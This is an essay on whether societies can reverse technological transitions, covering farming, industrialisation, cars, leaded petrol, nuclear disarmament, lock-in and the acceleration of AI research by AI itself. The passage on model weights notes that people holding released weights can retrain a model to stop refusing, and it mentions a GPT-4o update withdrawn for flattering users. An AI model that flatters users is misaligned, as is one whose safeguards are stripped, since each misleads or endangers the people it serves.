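# Irreversibility in rapid technological change: whether a society can still change course once a transition has begun

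## What a technological transition is and what changing course could mean

Some technological developments are easy to start and hard to undo. A company can build a first railway line in a few years, but once towns, jobs and laws have developed around railways, removing them is much harder than building them was. The question of irreversibility is how far a society can still change such a development after it has begun. Economists, historians and philosophers have studied this question mostly separately, and the main current case is artificial intelligence (AI).

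A technological transition is a change in a society's basic technology that reorganises its economy and institutions. The shifts to farming and to industry are examples, but a better plough is too small a change to count.

### Two transitions and how long they took

For nearly all of the 300,000 years or so that *Homo sapiens* has existed, people lived by hunting and gathering. Around 11,500 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean to the Persian Gulf, began to sow wild cereals. Over the following millennia, people in China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea took up farming independently. Wild wheat and barley took about two thousand years to become fully domesticated crops. Farming then took about three thousand more to spread from Anatolia to Britain, where people adopted it around 4000 BC and later partly gave it up for a while. Nobody living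 through this could have seen it as a single event, yet it changed nearly everything. Farmers settled down and stored grain, rulers taxed the grain, and towns, writing and armies followed. The world's population grew from a few million to a few hundred million by the time of the Roman Empire.

The Industrial Revolution went much faster. Historians usually date its first phase, in Britain, from about 1760 to 1840, when steam power, coal and mechanised spinning spread. Much of Western Europe, North America and Japan had industrialised by the early twentieth century, and large parts of Asia did so after 1950. Industrialisation brought factory wage labour, trade unions and mass schooling. It also led people to expect average incomes to rise, which had previously been exceptional.

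Eighty years is short compared with several thousand, but it is long enough for a parliament to notice what is happening. Britain's first water-powered cotton mill opened at Cromford in 1771. In 1833 Parliament passed the first law on child labour in textile mills with paid inspectors to enforce it. Sixty-two years was a shameful delay, and a great many children suffered because of it, but the factory system was still new enough for the law to shape it. Whether a third transition would leave time for that depends a good deal on its speed.

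### Acceleration, and AI that helps to build AI

Acceleration means a rising rate of technological progress, especially where new technology speeds up the development of further technology. A field can progress quickly at a steady rate without accelerating. The early steam age saw some acceleration. James Watt's engine worked well only after the ironmaster John Wilkinson had built a machine that could bore an accurate cylinder, and one of the first Watt engines then blew air into Wilkinson's furnaces. *Iron Makes Iron*, a 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, uses the term "weak recursion" for this pattern, in which a technology is a key input into its own production. In the steam age this process was slow because people still had to think of every improvement, and the speed of human thought did not increase between 1750 and 1850.

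AI could loosen that limit because it can do research. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better AI system. The better system then does more of the work on its successor, which arrives sooner or improves by more. In the full form, AI systems design and train their successors without people. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly overtake human intelligence.

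By late 2026, only the partial form exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's own work, reports that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company admits that lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and its experiments are better evidence. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring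 rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

People were still better than AI models at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a wrong direction and asked its models what they would have done instead. An AI judge preferred the suggestion of the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

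METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provides outside evidence. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and its staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, on an index that pools many benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI, with the true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Human researchers remain in control of the process. The near-doubling applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can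 score. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust.

Staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, yet progress only doubled. Some of that gap is probably overestimation, since earlier METR research found that developers can overrate the help they get from AI. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, may also explain some of it. Under this law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest runs as before, the whole runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. A twelvefold gain on 55% of the work, with no gain on the other 45% (such as waiting for a training run to finish), would almost exactly double the overall speed.

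Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released with that rating (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

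A doubling would still be far from enough for a runaway. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model, suppose each unit of improvement produces a fifth of a unit in the next round. Later rounds then add 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and so on, which totals a quarter of the first gain, and the acceleration ends. The loop sustains itself only if each unit produces at least one more. Naam acknowledges that the data are thin and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

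This dispute matters less than one might expect to whether a society can change course. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could bring hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Without assuming any self-improvement loop, they expect something like a century's worth of progress in a decade once AI can stand in for human researchers. If that is even roughly right, institutions that needed sixty-two years for a factory law would struggle to keep up, whether or not Naam is correct.

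Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society rather than its ability, so a great many merely competent systems could qualify by reorganising an economy before any superintelligence existed.

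### Four ways to change course

"Changing course" can mean reversing a development, halting it, slowing it or redirecting it. The car shows all four.

Reversing means undoing what has already spread. The Spanish city of Pontevedra began to close its old centre to most cars in 1999, and people now walk where they used to drive. Halting stops further growth but leaves existing cars in place. Singapore slowed growth before halting it. From 1990 it rationed permits for new vehicles so that the total number of vehicles could rise by about 3% a year. It later lowered that rate in steps, reaching zero for cars in 2018. Redirecting changes the kind of car people drive but leaves the amount of driving roughly the same. Norway dropped its purchase tax on electric cars in 1990 and later added other privileges, and by 2025 more than nine in ten new cars there were electric.

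For AI, reversing would mean withdrawing systems that people already use. Halting would mean not training more capable ones, and slowing would mean longer gaps between generations. Redirecting would mean building different systems, such as specialised tools for medicine instead of general agents that can do AI research. A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, such as training models above a set capability. Anthropic points out that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

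The difference between slowing a transition and halting it can matter a great deal. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that AI development is like driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where braking to 50 does not avert the danger and the driver has to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even a year or two of extra time would greatly reduce the risk, because today's models teach researchers a lot about how AI goes wrong, which the weak models of 2023 could not. Slowing makes sense if it gives researchers enough time to learn how to avoid the danger, and otherwise only postpones it.

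### Who acts, and in how much time

A carmaker, a government and all governments together have very different powers over the car. A single firm can sometimes redirect an industry by example. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let its competitors use the patent, and the belt is now in practically every car. But a firm that stopped making cars would lose its customers to competitors. Anthropic describes an AI company's position in much the same way, saying that one laboratory could pause at once, but the main effect would be that another took the lead.

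A state can do more, but only within its borders. From 1865 British law limited steam vehicles on the road to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament softened these rules in 1878 and lifted them for light vehicles in 1896. Historians disagree about how much they hurt British engineering, but they plainly didn't slow Karl Benz, who patented a petrol car in Germany in 1886. Some changes require every state to act. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021.

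Whether a society can change course also depends on how much time it has. Norway took thirty-five years to persuade buyers of new cars to go electric, and most cars on its roads in 2025 still burned fuel. The same policy would have failed if the goal had been to replace the whole fleet in five years.

Whether a society can change course depends on the kind of change, who is making it and how much time they have. A city can take cars out of its centre within a decade, as several have. All the world's states cannot abolish the car in that time, but they can take the lead out of petrol, given decades. Someone who answers the general question with a yes or a no has usually assumed a particular change, actor and timescale without saying so.

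The disagreement over whether to slow or pause AI is also largely about time, although it looks like one about the kind of change. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wants to slow it instead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international deal. Who has to act depends on how long the slowdown must last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so China has to be part of any solution. If a year or two were enough, as Amodei hopes, the leading companies and one government might manage much of it themselves.

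The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called outright for a slower pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported support from three of his main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX.

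## What makes a technological change irreversible

The value of a slower pace depends partly on which mistakes people could undo later. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every act is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it can't go back and use the land for something else that May. Since any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, a useful definition has to specify which earlier state people want back and how long they are prepared to wait for it.

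A change is strictly irreversible if no amount of money or time would undo it. It is practically irreversible if people could undo it, but only by giving up more than they would accept, or too late for it to matter. Death is strictly irreversible, but the loss of a forest often isn't, since forests can grow back, though this may take longer than the lifetimes of the people who knew the old one. Sunstein suggests that irreversibility is a matter of degree, and that the question is usually how much people would have to give up to reverse a change.

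Scientists often don't make clear which sense of "irreversible" they mean. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 papers that made substantial use of these concepts and found that only about a quarter defined them. Some papers used "irreversible" for changes that can never be undone, such as extinction. Others used it for changes that can't be undone on human timescales, which vary enormously. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a political horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

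Practical irreversibility also involves a judgement about which costs are acceptable. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, while Britain considered the same change in the 1960s and rejected it as too expensive. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each only describes the world or partly evaluates it. A physicist who calls the mixing of milk into coffee irreversible is describing a physical process, whereas a British minister who said the same of driving on the left would mostly be reporting what voters are willing to pay for.

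Irreversible changes need not be bad or even important. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein notes, and calls for no special precautions. Most people hope that the eradication of smallpox is irreversible too.

### Lost options and states without an exit

In the economics of investment, spending is irreversible when the buyer cannot get the money back. An advertising campaign has no resale value, whereas the owner of a government bond can sell it the same day. Most equipment lies somewhere in between. A company that pays $10 billion for a data centre and could resell it for $4 billion has sunk the other six. Sunstein takes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck the point that such a company gives up more than money. Before it paid, it could have waited for news about demand, and now it can't. It loses that choice even if the data centre turns out to be a good investment.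 (Quasi-option value is the extra value of a choice that keeps alternatives open while information arrives.)

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this idea to nature in 1974. They imagined a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to clear-cutting. Even if both uses look equally good today, only preservation lets the authorities change their minds next year. Real cases are seldom this simple. Sunstein notes that protecting the climate also sinks money into equipment and may push countries towards nuclear power, which could do irreversible harm.

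Ecological models start from the system rather than the person choosing. Suppose a lake or a forest can be in one of several states and has some chance each year of moving from one to another. A state is absorbing if the chance of leaving it is zero, and persistent if the chance is small but positive. With a 1% chance of leaving each year, a system stays in a state for 100 years on average, and the probability that it is still there after thirty years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. A government with a thirty-year plan can treat that state as nearly permanent, but over 10,000 years the system will almost certainly leave it. Small yearly risks of entering an absorbing state are more worrying than they look, because they add up and the system can never leave once it has entered. At 1% a year, the chance of having entered reaches 63% within a century.

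Extinction is an absorbing state, one that cannot be left once entered. Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023) gives an example of a state that is at least very persistent. If the Amazon rainforest turned into something like savannah, it would have no viable way back for several centuries, even if temperatures returned to their current level. Whether a society's values could become fixed in a similar way is a separate and much harder question.

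### Four layers of a technology

Some parts of a technology are easier to undo than others. Jan Bergen's *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (2017) sets two conditions for a reversible technology: people must be able to stop developing and deploying it, and to undo its undesirable outcomes. Germany met the first condition when it shut its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023. It is far from meeting the second, because nuclear waste has to be managed for 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. Bergen concludes that reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on the technology and the setting.

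A technology can be divided further into four layers. Knowledge is what people know about making and using it, including skills they cannot write down. Artefacts and capacity are the machines, plus the factories and materials for making more. Adoption is how widely people use the technology and how far they have arranged their lives around it. Effects are what it has already done to bodies, landscapes and institutions.

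Leaded petrol shows that some layers of a technological change can be more reversible than others. Adoption reversed, though slowly. Capacity shrank, but the additive is still made because many small piston-engined aircraft burn leaded fuel. The recipe remains in old patents and textbooks, where it does little harm because drivers have no reason to want leaded petrol back. The effects have reversed only in part. Average lead levels in the blood of young American children fell by more than 90% between the late 1970s and the 2010s, but the damage that lead did to the brains of children in 1975 is largely permanent, and some of the metal is still in their bones.

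Some technological changes are irreversible only because of their effects, as when a species goes extinct. In the nineteenth century, American hunters learned by telegraph where passenger pigeons were nesting and sent the dead birds to market by rail. The last passenger pigeon died at Cincinnati Zoo in 1914, and dismantling the country's telegraph and railway lines would not have brought the species back.

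Biologists have proposed editing the genome of the band-tailed pigeon until it resembles its extinct relative, the passenger pigeon. It is unclear whether that would undo the extinction. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, observes that a remedy may be inadequate, or that outsiders may never know whether it is adequate. His earlier paper suggests that even a very good substitute may leave people with the same loss, because they value a species as something unique.

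### Whether people could uninvent nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a common objection to nuclear disarmament, that nobody can uninvent the bomb, is only partly true. They accept that the physics will remain available in libraries. But designing a weapon, they argue, also takes tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and learn from one another and by practice, such as how to ride a bicycle. If nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for, say, two generations, much of this knowledge might die out, and later engineers would have to reinvent the weapon instead of copying it.

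Part of the evidence for this argument comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In the chapter version, in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner expected the work there to be easy once the nuclear material was available. The first staffing plan allowed for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and many of their hardest problems had been in practical engineering.

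Copying was also slow. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in 1945. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet designers with Stalin's full backing still needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer, even though British scientists had worked on the first bomb.

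MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even very large computer programs did not replace judgement, which newcomers acquired by working alongside experienced colleagues and seeing their own predictions tested. During a three-year US testing moratorium that began in 1958, some senior people left, and those who stayed came to trust their calculations more. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how much weapons deteriorate with age. This is the most direct evidence that such judgement can decay, but it covers only three years, and the laboratories recovered.

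There are good reasons to discount part of this argument. Many designers opposed a ban on testing, so they had a motive to say nothing could replace tests, though the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the opposite interest, did not contradict them. The Soviet and British programmes had to produce their own nuclear material as well as design a bomb, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that anyone starting again would know the task is feasible, which is a large advantage. Related skills would survive in civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work, and a crude device might take much less skill than the ones governments have built.

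An American experiment in the 1960s supports part of this last concession. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified information. The laboratory considered their design credible. However, they did not have to build it, and tacit knowledge matters at least as much in building a weapon as in designing one.

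The argument still holds as a claim about time, since disarmed countries could rearm but would probably need years to do it. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, and suggests that other countries might detect a slow attempt at reinvention before it succeeded. Nick Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes disarmament as a spectrum. At one end, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps the components. Further along, it gives up all its weapons and the means of producing them, and it could go further still by closing its civilian reactors. Each step would make rearming harder, though none would stop a state that was determined enough.

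Ritchie adds that the intention to rearm matters as much as the capacity. To sustain a weapons programme, governments have to keep funding it, recruiting people to it, and believing that the weapons are worth having. If they stop, the programme can break down without anyone having decided to end it.

### The release of an AI model's weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that developers adjust during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a company can withdraw a model if it keeps the weights on its own servers but can't once it loses control of them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users excessively. In February 2023, Meta began to share its LLaMA model with approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted the weights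 on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests did not get them back.

Publishing a model's weights is close to strictly irreversible for the weights themselves, because one surviving copy is enough to make any number of others. AI differs most from nuclear weapons in this respect. A bomb designer's skill is lost if the designer dies without having taught anyone, whereas a model's skill, including skill that no engineer could put into words, is stored in a file that people can copy exactly. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

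The other layers are less fixed. Large models need expensive chips, which wear out and which governments can track to some extent. People also stop using old models. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse, and then published it. The file is still freely available, but few people have any use for it, so it matters little that the release can't be undone. Publishing a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would be just as irreversible, and the consequences might be irreversible too.

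Many users like that an open release is permanent, because no company can later withdraw the model or raise its price. But permanence also means that the developer has to be right about the model's worst uses before publication, including uses nobody has thought of yet. This requirement is modest for a weak model but becomes demanding as models get stronger.

### Hysteresis

Many changes can be reversed, but only by doing more than removing what caused them. This property of a system is called hysteresis. For example, a subscription service that becomes more useful as more people join might be worth 40 a month to its only subscriber and 70 to each subscriber if everyone has joined. When a share *x* of the population subscribes, it is worth 40 + 30*x*. People subscribe if the service is worth more to them than its price.

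Suppose the price of a service starts at 100 and gradually falls. At 60 nobody subscribes, because the service is worth less than that without other subscribers. Just below 40 the first people join, which makes the service more attractive to the rest, and soon everyone has it. If the government then tries to reverse this with a tax that brings the price back to 60, nobody leaves, because the service is now worth 70 to them. Adoption collapses only when the price rises above 70. A price drop from 41 to 39 was therefore enough to start adoption, but reversing it takes an increase of more than 31.

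At any price between 40 and 70, both full adoption and no adoption are stable, and which one a society ends up with depends on its history. A society can also reverse full adoption without raising the price. At a price of 55, the service is worth having only if more than half the population subscribes, since that is when 40 + 30*x* exceeds 55. If the government could persuade more than half of the subscribers to switch to something else at the same time, the rest would follow without any further tax.

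The wider the gap between the two thresholds, the closer hysteresis comes to irreversibility. If adoption collapsed only at 700, few governments would even try to reverse it. The gap is very wide for the Greenland ice sheet. Global Tipping Points describes the loss of ice sheets as technically reversible, but Greenland would regain its lost ice only if the global temperature fell below its pre-industrial level. Ice also builds up far more slowly than it melts, and by a different process, so no government now in office could restore it.

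### Crossing a threshold for a short time

The point of no return, after which a given change of course is no longer available, can come later than the crossing of a threshold. Suppose the price of the subscription drops to 35 and a tax brings it back to 55 two years later. At 35 everyone wants to subscribe, but people take time to do it. If 5% of the population joins each year, 10% have subscribed when the tax arrives. The service is worth only 43 to them, so they leave. If 30% joins each year, 60% have subscribed by then, the service is worth 58, and everyone else joins despite the tax. The tax can no longer reverse adoption once half the population has joined, which takes ten years at the slower rate and twenty months at the faster one.

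Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied similar reasoning to global warming. They modelled four parts of the climate system that could tip, and calculated how high warming could peak and how long it could take to return below 1.5°C without tipping them. An ice sheet melts so slowly that the temperature can pass the threshold and come back down before the loss becomes self-sustaining. The Amazon rainforest and the Indian summer monsoon could change within decades, so an overshoot would have to be much smaller or shorter to avoid tipping them.

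The thresholds that scientists believe are closest belong to slow systems, which is some comfort. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), study co-author Peter Cox concludes that it is always worth trying to slow and reverse climate change. Steven Lade, a scientist not involved in the study, worried that people would misread the result as permission to do nothing for a century. That would be a mistake, because an overshoot is safe only if the temperature comes down in time.

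Whether people can reverse a change in time depends on how quickly they notice a problem and respond, compared with how quickly the system changes. In the subscription example, a government that needs two years to introduce its tax has eight years to spare in the slow version but is four months too late in the fast one. Some systems can tip without crossing any threshold if conditions change faster than the systems can adapt. A town that loses 2% of its original jobs every year for twenty years has time to attract new employers and retrain people. If it loses the same 40% in a single year, it may never recover.

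Some changes involving AI become hard to reverse quickly, and others slowly. Downloading a set of weights takes hours at most, so a company that publishes them and deletes them a day later cannot, for practical purposes, undo the release. Dependence on AI builds up much more slowly. A firm that hands its bookkeeping to AI agents for six months still employs people who can do the books. After fifteen years it may not, for the same reason that a country could forget how to design a bomb. A firm can therefore sensibly try AI bookkeeping and withdraw it if it goes badly, but a company cannot do the same with the release of weights.

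## Why a transition becomes harder to stop as it proceeds

A transition becomes harder to stop in large part because other people adapt to it. A firm that has relied on AI bookkeeping for fifteen years may struggle to give it up even if its staff still remember how to do the books. By then colleges may have stopped training bookkeepers, suppliers may send invoices that only software can read, and competitors may have cut their prices. The firm can't reverse any of those decisions. A transition can also be hard to stop because people find out too late what a technology does, or because rivals who would all like to slow down are each afraid to do so alone.

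### How a small lead can decide a market

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes more attractive as more people use it. Telephones are an example, as are products that become cheaper or more reliable as manufacturers learn from experience. Brian Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that chance can then lock a market into one of two technologies, and not necessarily the better one. Lock-in means that the range of likely outcomes narrows sharply and stays narrow.

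In Arthur's model, people replace an outdated machine with one of two new technologies, A or B. They choose one at a time, in random order, and keep what they chose. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose each person's favourite is worth 2 points more to them than the alternative, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 points to its value. The first few people follow their own taste. Someone who prefers B will take A only if A's lead is worth more than the 2 points they give up, so A has to be ahead by more than 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 adopters. Once it is, everyone chooses A whatever their taste, and each new choice increases the lead.

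Until one technology locks in the market, the lead goes up and down like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as the gambler's ruin problem, which has an exact solution. If people consider A and B equally good and choose by taste, lock-in takes 25 adoptions on average. Each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning, but a lead of two adopters raises A's chance to 70%, so the order in which people's old machines happen to break down could matter a great deal. This is path dependence, the dependence of later outcomes on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise.

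A market takes longer to lock in when the returns to adoption are weaker. If each earlier adopter added 0.05 points instead of 0.5, a technology would need a lead of more than 40 adopters, which would take nearly 1,700 adoptions on average. A government would then have far longer to redirect the market.

The government would also pay far less by acting early. Suppose it tries to reopen a locked-in market by paying each newcomer just enough to choose B. If A leads by 6, the government has to win over two people, at a total cost of about 5.5 points. If A leads by 20, it has to win over sixteen in a row, most of whom demand more because A is further ahead, at a total cost of about 100 points. The lead is a little over three times as large, but reopening the market costs about eighteen times as much. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, adds that a small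 subsidy achieves nothing in a locked-in market, while a large one may drive out the leading technology, so a government that wants both to survive has trouble finding the right amount.

Some technologies have diminishing returns to adoption. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers run out of good places for dams, which makes its competitors more attractive and allows several technologies to coexist. Even with increasing returns, two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption run out early enough. AI has both increasing and diminishing returns. Developers learn from users, and other companies build products around the leading models, but rapid growth also drives up the price of chips and electricity.

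Arthur's model also doesn't let adopters wait or keep the old machine. It therefore explains why a society may struggle to redirect a transition, say from general AI agents to specialised medical tools, but not why a society couldn't halt one.

### The typewriter keyboard and its critics

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its metal arms would jam less often. Remington took over production in 1873, but at the beginning of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States. Competitors had already found ways to avoid jamming altogether, and some sold a more sensible keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

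In David's account, touch typing made QWERTY hard to displace. It appeared in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners picked the layout that offices had. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well, because by then they could change a keyboard cheaply, while typists couldn't easily unlearn the layout they knew.

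David attributes the persistence of the QWERTY keyboard to three conditions. Typists' skills had to match their machines, the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists could not recover the time they had spent learning. None of these conditions depends on stupidity or a conspiracy against a better keyboard.

The claim that a much better keyboard existed is the weak part of the story. August Dvorak and a colleague patented a rival layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Puffert accepts in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the dispute, that the experiments behind the dramatic claims were dubious. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer give Dvorak's layout an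 advantage of 2 to 6% at most, although Donald Norman, a leading authority on ergonomics, puts it at about 10%. Kay (2013) goes further in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, describing QWERTY and its foreign variants as highly efficient answers to the problems of their time.

The objection applies beyond keyboards. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices often last, and that some turn out badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen. They doubt that markets often make mistakes that people could have recognised and avoided, because anyone who sees a better technology can make money from it. Suppose A is worth 10 points at first and gains 1 point with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. If people consider only what each is worth now, they all choose A. After ninety adoptions, A is worth 19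 points to a newcomer, but B would have been worth 31. A company that owned B and understood this could sell it at a loss until it caught on, then raise the price.

That remedy works only if somebody owns B and can foresee how good it will become. Puffert replies that the cases in dispute usually involve new technologies whose prospects nobody knew. He also offers a better example than the keyboard: British railways kept using small, badly maintained coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although one estimate suggests that larger ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law obliged the railways either to carry these wagons or to pay their owners high compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the small wagons. The change came after the Second World War,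 once the state had nationalised both the railways and the mines.

Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that large, avoidable and purely commercial mistakes are rare, but this is less reassuring for a society that wants to change course. If replacing QWERTY would cost more than it gained, as they believe, the choice of keyboard is practically irreversible whether or not it was a mistake. Their argument also depends on the people harmed by a bad choice being able to pay for a better one. Office managers could do that for typists, but children who breathed lead from car exhausts could not pay drivers to use a different fuel.

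### Momentum and the AI build-out

Real technologies acquire defenders, who are absent from Arthur's model. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power, said that large systems gain "momentum" as they mature. As Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) summarise the idea in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, many companies, public agencies, professional societies and colleges grow up around the machines, and their members keep the system moving in its established direction. Engineers have skills that are worth less elsewhere, and managers resist inventions that would disrupt what they control.

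According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), Hughes thought that social pressures shape technology along with what is scientifically possible, and that these pressures can hold it back as well as push it on. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, compares Chicago's single, cheap power network in the early twentieth century with London's. London had 65 utilities and 49 types of supply system because Parliament had let local authorities, some with medieval boundaries, keep control of electricity in their areas. British engineering was as good as anyone's, but Londoners got expensive electricity because of this political choice, made while the industry was young.

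A transition becomes harder to stop partly because investors can't get back the money they have spent. Take the data centre from the earlier example, which costs $10 billion to build and would sell for $4 billion. Suppose its owner expects it to earn $11 billion over its life after running costs. Before construction, a new rule that reduced those earnings by $2 billion would be enough to stop the project. Once the building is finished, a rule would have to reduce them by more than $7 billion before the owner preferred to sell. A government with the same powers is therefore much less able to halt the project after construction. The owner also has a much stronger reason to lobby against the rule, with $6 billion now to lose.

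The AI build-out is quickly putting large sums at stake. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports a Bloomberg count of more than $3 trillion in future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late October. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists plans by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026 alone. Tom's Hardware put the four companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, it would rise about eightyfold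 in five years.

These figures overstate the momentum because a commitment isn't yet a sunk cost. A company may be able to cancel an order or sublet a building. Chips also age quickly, so AI companies have to keep buying new hardware, whereas railway owners could earn income from the same track for decades. Each purchase gives the companies, their lenders and governments another chance to stop.

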